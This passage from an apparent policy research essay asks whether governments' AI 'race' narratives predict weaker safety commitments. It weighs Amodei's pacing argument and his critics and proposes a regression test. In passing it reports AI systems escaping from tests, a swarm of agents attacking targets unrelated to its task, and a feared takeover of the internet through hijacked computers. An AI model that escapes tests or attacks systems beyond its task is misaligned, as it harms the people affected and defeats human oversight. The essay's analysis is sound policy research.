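In this formula, n is the number of periods and r is how strongly outcomes in the same country resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.8, three British periods count as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.2 cases. Britain's score for testing capacity is the same in all three periods, so for that outcome they count as one case.

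Governments also copy each other, so the nine cases are not fully independent. Several governments founded their institutes after the same summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and von der Leyen borrowed a slogan from the head of an American company.

### Four other explanations

Alternatively, governments may choose a weak safety policy first and then find a story to justify it. The American timing fits this well. In Britain the policy also came first, but it was new money for safety, which preceded Burnham's warning. However, India chose light rules and Australia dropped its planned guardrails, both without describing a race, so a government that wants weaker rules evidently doesn't need a race narrative to justify them.

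Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* takes the opposite position, arguing from case studies that narratives drive AI law because what policymakers believe about AI determines what they think a law should cover. The table could fail to show such an effect, since it records whether duties exist but ignores most of their scope. A race narrative may also mainly affect policies other than safety policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. It traces chip export controls largely to two sources, one of which is the idea of governing AI through computing power. Export controls are not safety policy as defined here, so the table would not show that influence either.

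Another possible explanation is that leading AI states have both more rivalry and more to lose from rules. This could explain why the EU regulates models that mostly come from American companies, while Washington does not. It does not explain why China, which has a large industry to protect, imposes more legal duties than most countries, or why Canada, Japan, India and Australia, which have little frontier industry to protect, have so far imposed none.

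The governing party best explains the American change, because the story and the reporting duty both changed on the day the presidency changed parties, but it explains very little elsewhere. British Labour governments told two different stories within two years. Albanese's government dropped guardrails and later promised a regulator. Von der Leyen led the European Commission through all three of its stories. Two South Korean presidents from opposing parties shared the goal of becoming a top-three AI power.

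Security fears might increase some kinds of testing while reducing cooperation. The evidence fits the part about testing. The American institute wants to examine Chinese models, and Britain's set up a team on criminal misuse when it added "security" to its name. The three governments with the highest capacity scores are also the three members of AUKUS, a defence pact. This overlap suggests a link between security concerns and testing, though it may be a coincidence, and Britain's institute began with a broader remit.

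The cases give less support to the half of the hypothesis about cooperation. The United States tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet fear of a misunderstood accident probably helped produce the incident channel. Security fears may make governments less willing to share technology but more willing to share warnings, and a single score for international commitments can't distinguish these effects.

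No single explanation fits all nine governments. Party differences and the weak legal basis of Biden's order are enough to explain the American change. Security fears explain testing capacity better than a race narrative does. The escape of AI systems from tests is probably a better explanation for the changes of late 2026 in Britain and Australia than any of the four.

### The case that the race is real

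These comparisons all treat the race as a story that a government can choose to tell. A defender of race language can reply that the race is real and that safety depends on who is ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes an unusually strong version of this argument because it also calls for a slowdown.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, begins with two dangers. AI systems have been speeding up the development of their own successors since about the summer of 2026, and in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

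On this view, a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

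China limits how far the first two steps can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the central passage, where Amodei says a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take risks that American companies avoid. Even if those projects kept control of their AI, he argues, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. On this view, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead.

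Under this argument, if American companies were nine months ahead and needed 24 months of extra safety work, they could safely give up nine months, but the other 15 would have to come from slowing China down or from an agreement with it. Export controls therefore count as a safety measure. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic had argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies already hold a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

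Amodei accepts much of the mechanism behind the claim that race narratives predict weaker safety commitments. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he called the objection that American safety laws would let China jump ahead "absolutely correct", but he concluded that the United States had to find a way to have both safety and the lead. Trump and Amodei thus describe the rivalry with China in similar terms, but Trump concludes that warnings are a distraction, while Amodei wants compulsory testing.

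Critics disagree about whether the American lead is long enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead allows. Lifland therefore considers an agreement with China necessary, and would pause AI research first to show Beijing that the United States was serious. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China, but calls Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". On the other side, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

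Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what it would mean to lead. A country might have the best model while its rival has more robots, factories or trained engineers, and higher test scores don't mean it can build more drones. Bauschard also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself, because it says AI may escape human control when discussing safety but treats it as an obedient weapon of the state when discussing China. This is not quite fair, since Amodei does allow that Chinese projects could lose control. The stronger objection is that a lead in models may not bring military domination, because Amodei's argument depends on that step and the quoted passage supports it only with the example of drones.

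A large American lead could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought the United States was about to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win a war. Amadori and colleagues point out that even the winning state might not stay stable at home.

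The plan's last step is its least secure, because it asks China to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by People's Daily, called it contradictory to seek China's help while restricting its chips. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), Lorenzo Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about the threat but thinks that emphasising it makes cooperation harder for Western governments too. Falcucci cites an unnamed study of public opinion and concedes that it did not cover political leaders.

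Events since September partly support both sides. The incident channel shows that hostile language does not prevent every deal. But the Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, and neither has announced steps to do that.

Commercial interest is a further reason for caution, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without legal backing, since bank supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told People's Daily that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models.

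Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, also feels pressure to compete. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he wrote that he expected AI to take over his speciality within a year. Other companies would carry on if he stopped, he wrote, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also distrusted Anthropic and wanted advanced AI to be open and cheap. His account supports Amodei's view that the competition is real, but Liu describes a race between companies, and his distrust of Anthropic, an American company, makes him keener to take part.

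In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but now also proposes American laws that would require risk assessments, government or licensed testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. Amodei adds that a White House accord on "super intelligence" has advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. This counts somewhat against the claim that race narratives predict weaker safety commitments, since the administration talks openly about winning. The American score for legal duties stays at 0, however, because the accord advocates these measures without requiring them.

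The claim that race narratives predict weaker safety commitments could be true even if Amodei is right about China. A leader can describe a real race accurately and still persuade officials to cut corners on safety. Researchers could separate the effect of the narrative from the effect of the race itself by comparing governments that face similar rivals with similar capabilities but describe them differently.

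### A larger test

The 95 published strategies that Faveri and Bhasin found would be enough for a serious test, although researchers would need to translate the 21 outside the coded sample of 74 or request them from governments. Two people should code each text independently, without seeing the country's safety record, and the researchers should report the coders' agreement on race plots separately from their agreement on villains. One speech per government would be a useful second source.

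To test whether a strategy's language predicts safety policy, researchers must measure outcomes that come after the text. One reasonable rule is to measure safety policy on the day a government publishes its strategy and again two years later. Older strategies make this difficult because 68 countries had already published one by the end of 2022, when there was little safety policy to measure. Where a newer version exists, researchers should use it and match it to the government in office.

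The analysis could then use this regression, which estimates how each factor relates to later safety policy while holding the others constant:

Later safety = a + b1 Race + b2 Rival + b3 (Race × Rival) + b4 AI threat + b5 Earlier safety + b6 Capability + b7 Government + error

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Later safety | One outcome, such as legal duties, two years after the text |
| a | The expected outcome when every other term is zero |
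| Race | 1 if the text has a race plot, otherwise 0 |
| Rival | 1 if it has a rival-state villain, otherwise 0 |
| Race × Rival | 1 only if it has both |
| AI threat | 1 if AI itself is a villain, otherwise 0 |
| Earlier safety | The same outcome on the day of publication |
| Capability | The country's strength in AI, such as its share of the world's AI computing power |
| Government | The governing party's position on regulation in general |
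| Error | Everything the other terms leave out |

Suppose the results were b1 = −0.1, b2 = +0.2 and b3 = −0.5. A race plot alone would then go with slightly weaker safety policy (−0.1) and a rival alone with slightly stronger policy (+0.2), but the two together would go with clearly weaker policy (−0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4). The claim's most distinctive prediction is that, among governments that fear the same kind of rival, those with a race plot have weaker safety policy than those without one. This means b1 + b3 should be negative. In this example it is −0.6.

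Several of the rival explanations correspond to terms in the equation. If weak policy comes first, the earlier safety term should account for much of the story's apparent effect. Likewise, the capability term should account for much of it if the real cause is AI strength, and the government term should if the cause is party. To test the explanation based on security fears, researchers would run the regression separately for testing capacity and for international commitments, and check whether b2 is positive for the first and negative for the second. An ordered model would suit these scores better than ordinary regression because it does not assume that a step from 0 to 1 equals one from 1 to 2.

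The sample size is a harder problem. For a simple correlation r, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level, the number of countries needed is roughly:

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is about 85. Running the formula backwards shows what smaller samples could detect:

| Countries | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
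|---|---|
| 5 (those here with yearly safety money) | 0.96 |
| 9 (all those compared here) | 0.82 |
| 69 | 0.33 |
| 74 | 0.32 |
| 85 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 0.28 |

EU members share the AI Act, so their legal duties are not independent. If all 27 are among the 95 cases, counting them as one leaves a sample of 69.

Rival-state villains are probably rare as well, since few strategies have national security as a goal. A correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a gap in safety policy of 0.6 standard deviations between texts with and without such a villain if half the texts had one, but about 1.4 standard deviations if only 5 percent did. The control terms usually make the correlation even harder to detect.

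Another 30 governments were writing AI strategies at the end of 2025. Researchers could publish their coding rule and predictions before those strategies appear, which would stop them from choosing a measure after seeing that it had changed.

A test of safety budgets across 95 countries is not feasible yet, because the international network of institutes has only ten members and many governments have no safety budget to measure. Recording those governments' budgets as zero would mostly measure which countries are rich enough to have an institute. It would be more useful to track the ten members' budgets every year, through changes of leader and narrative, and to treat each country's years as related observations.
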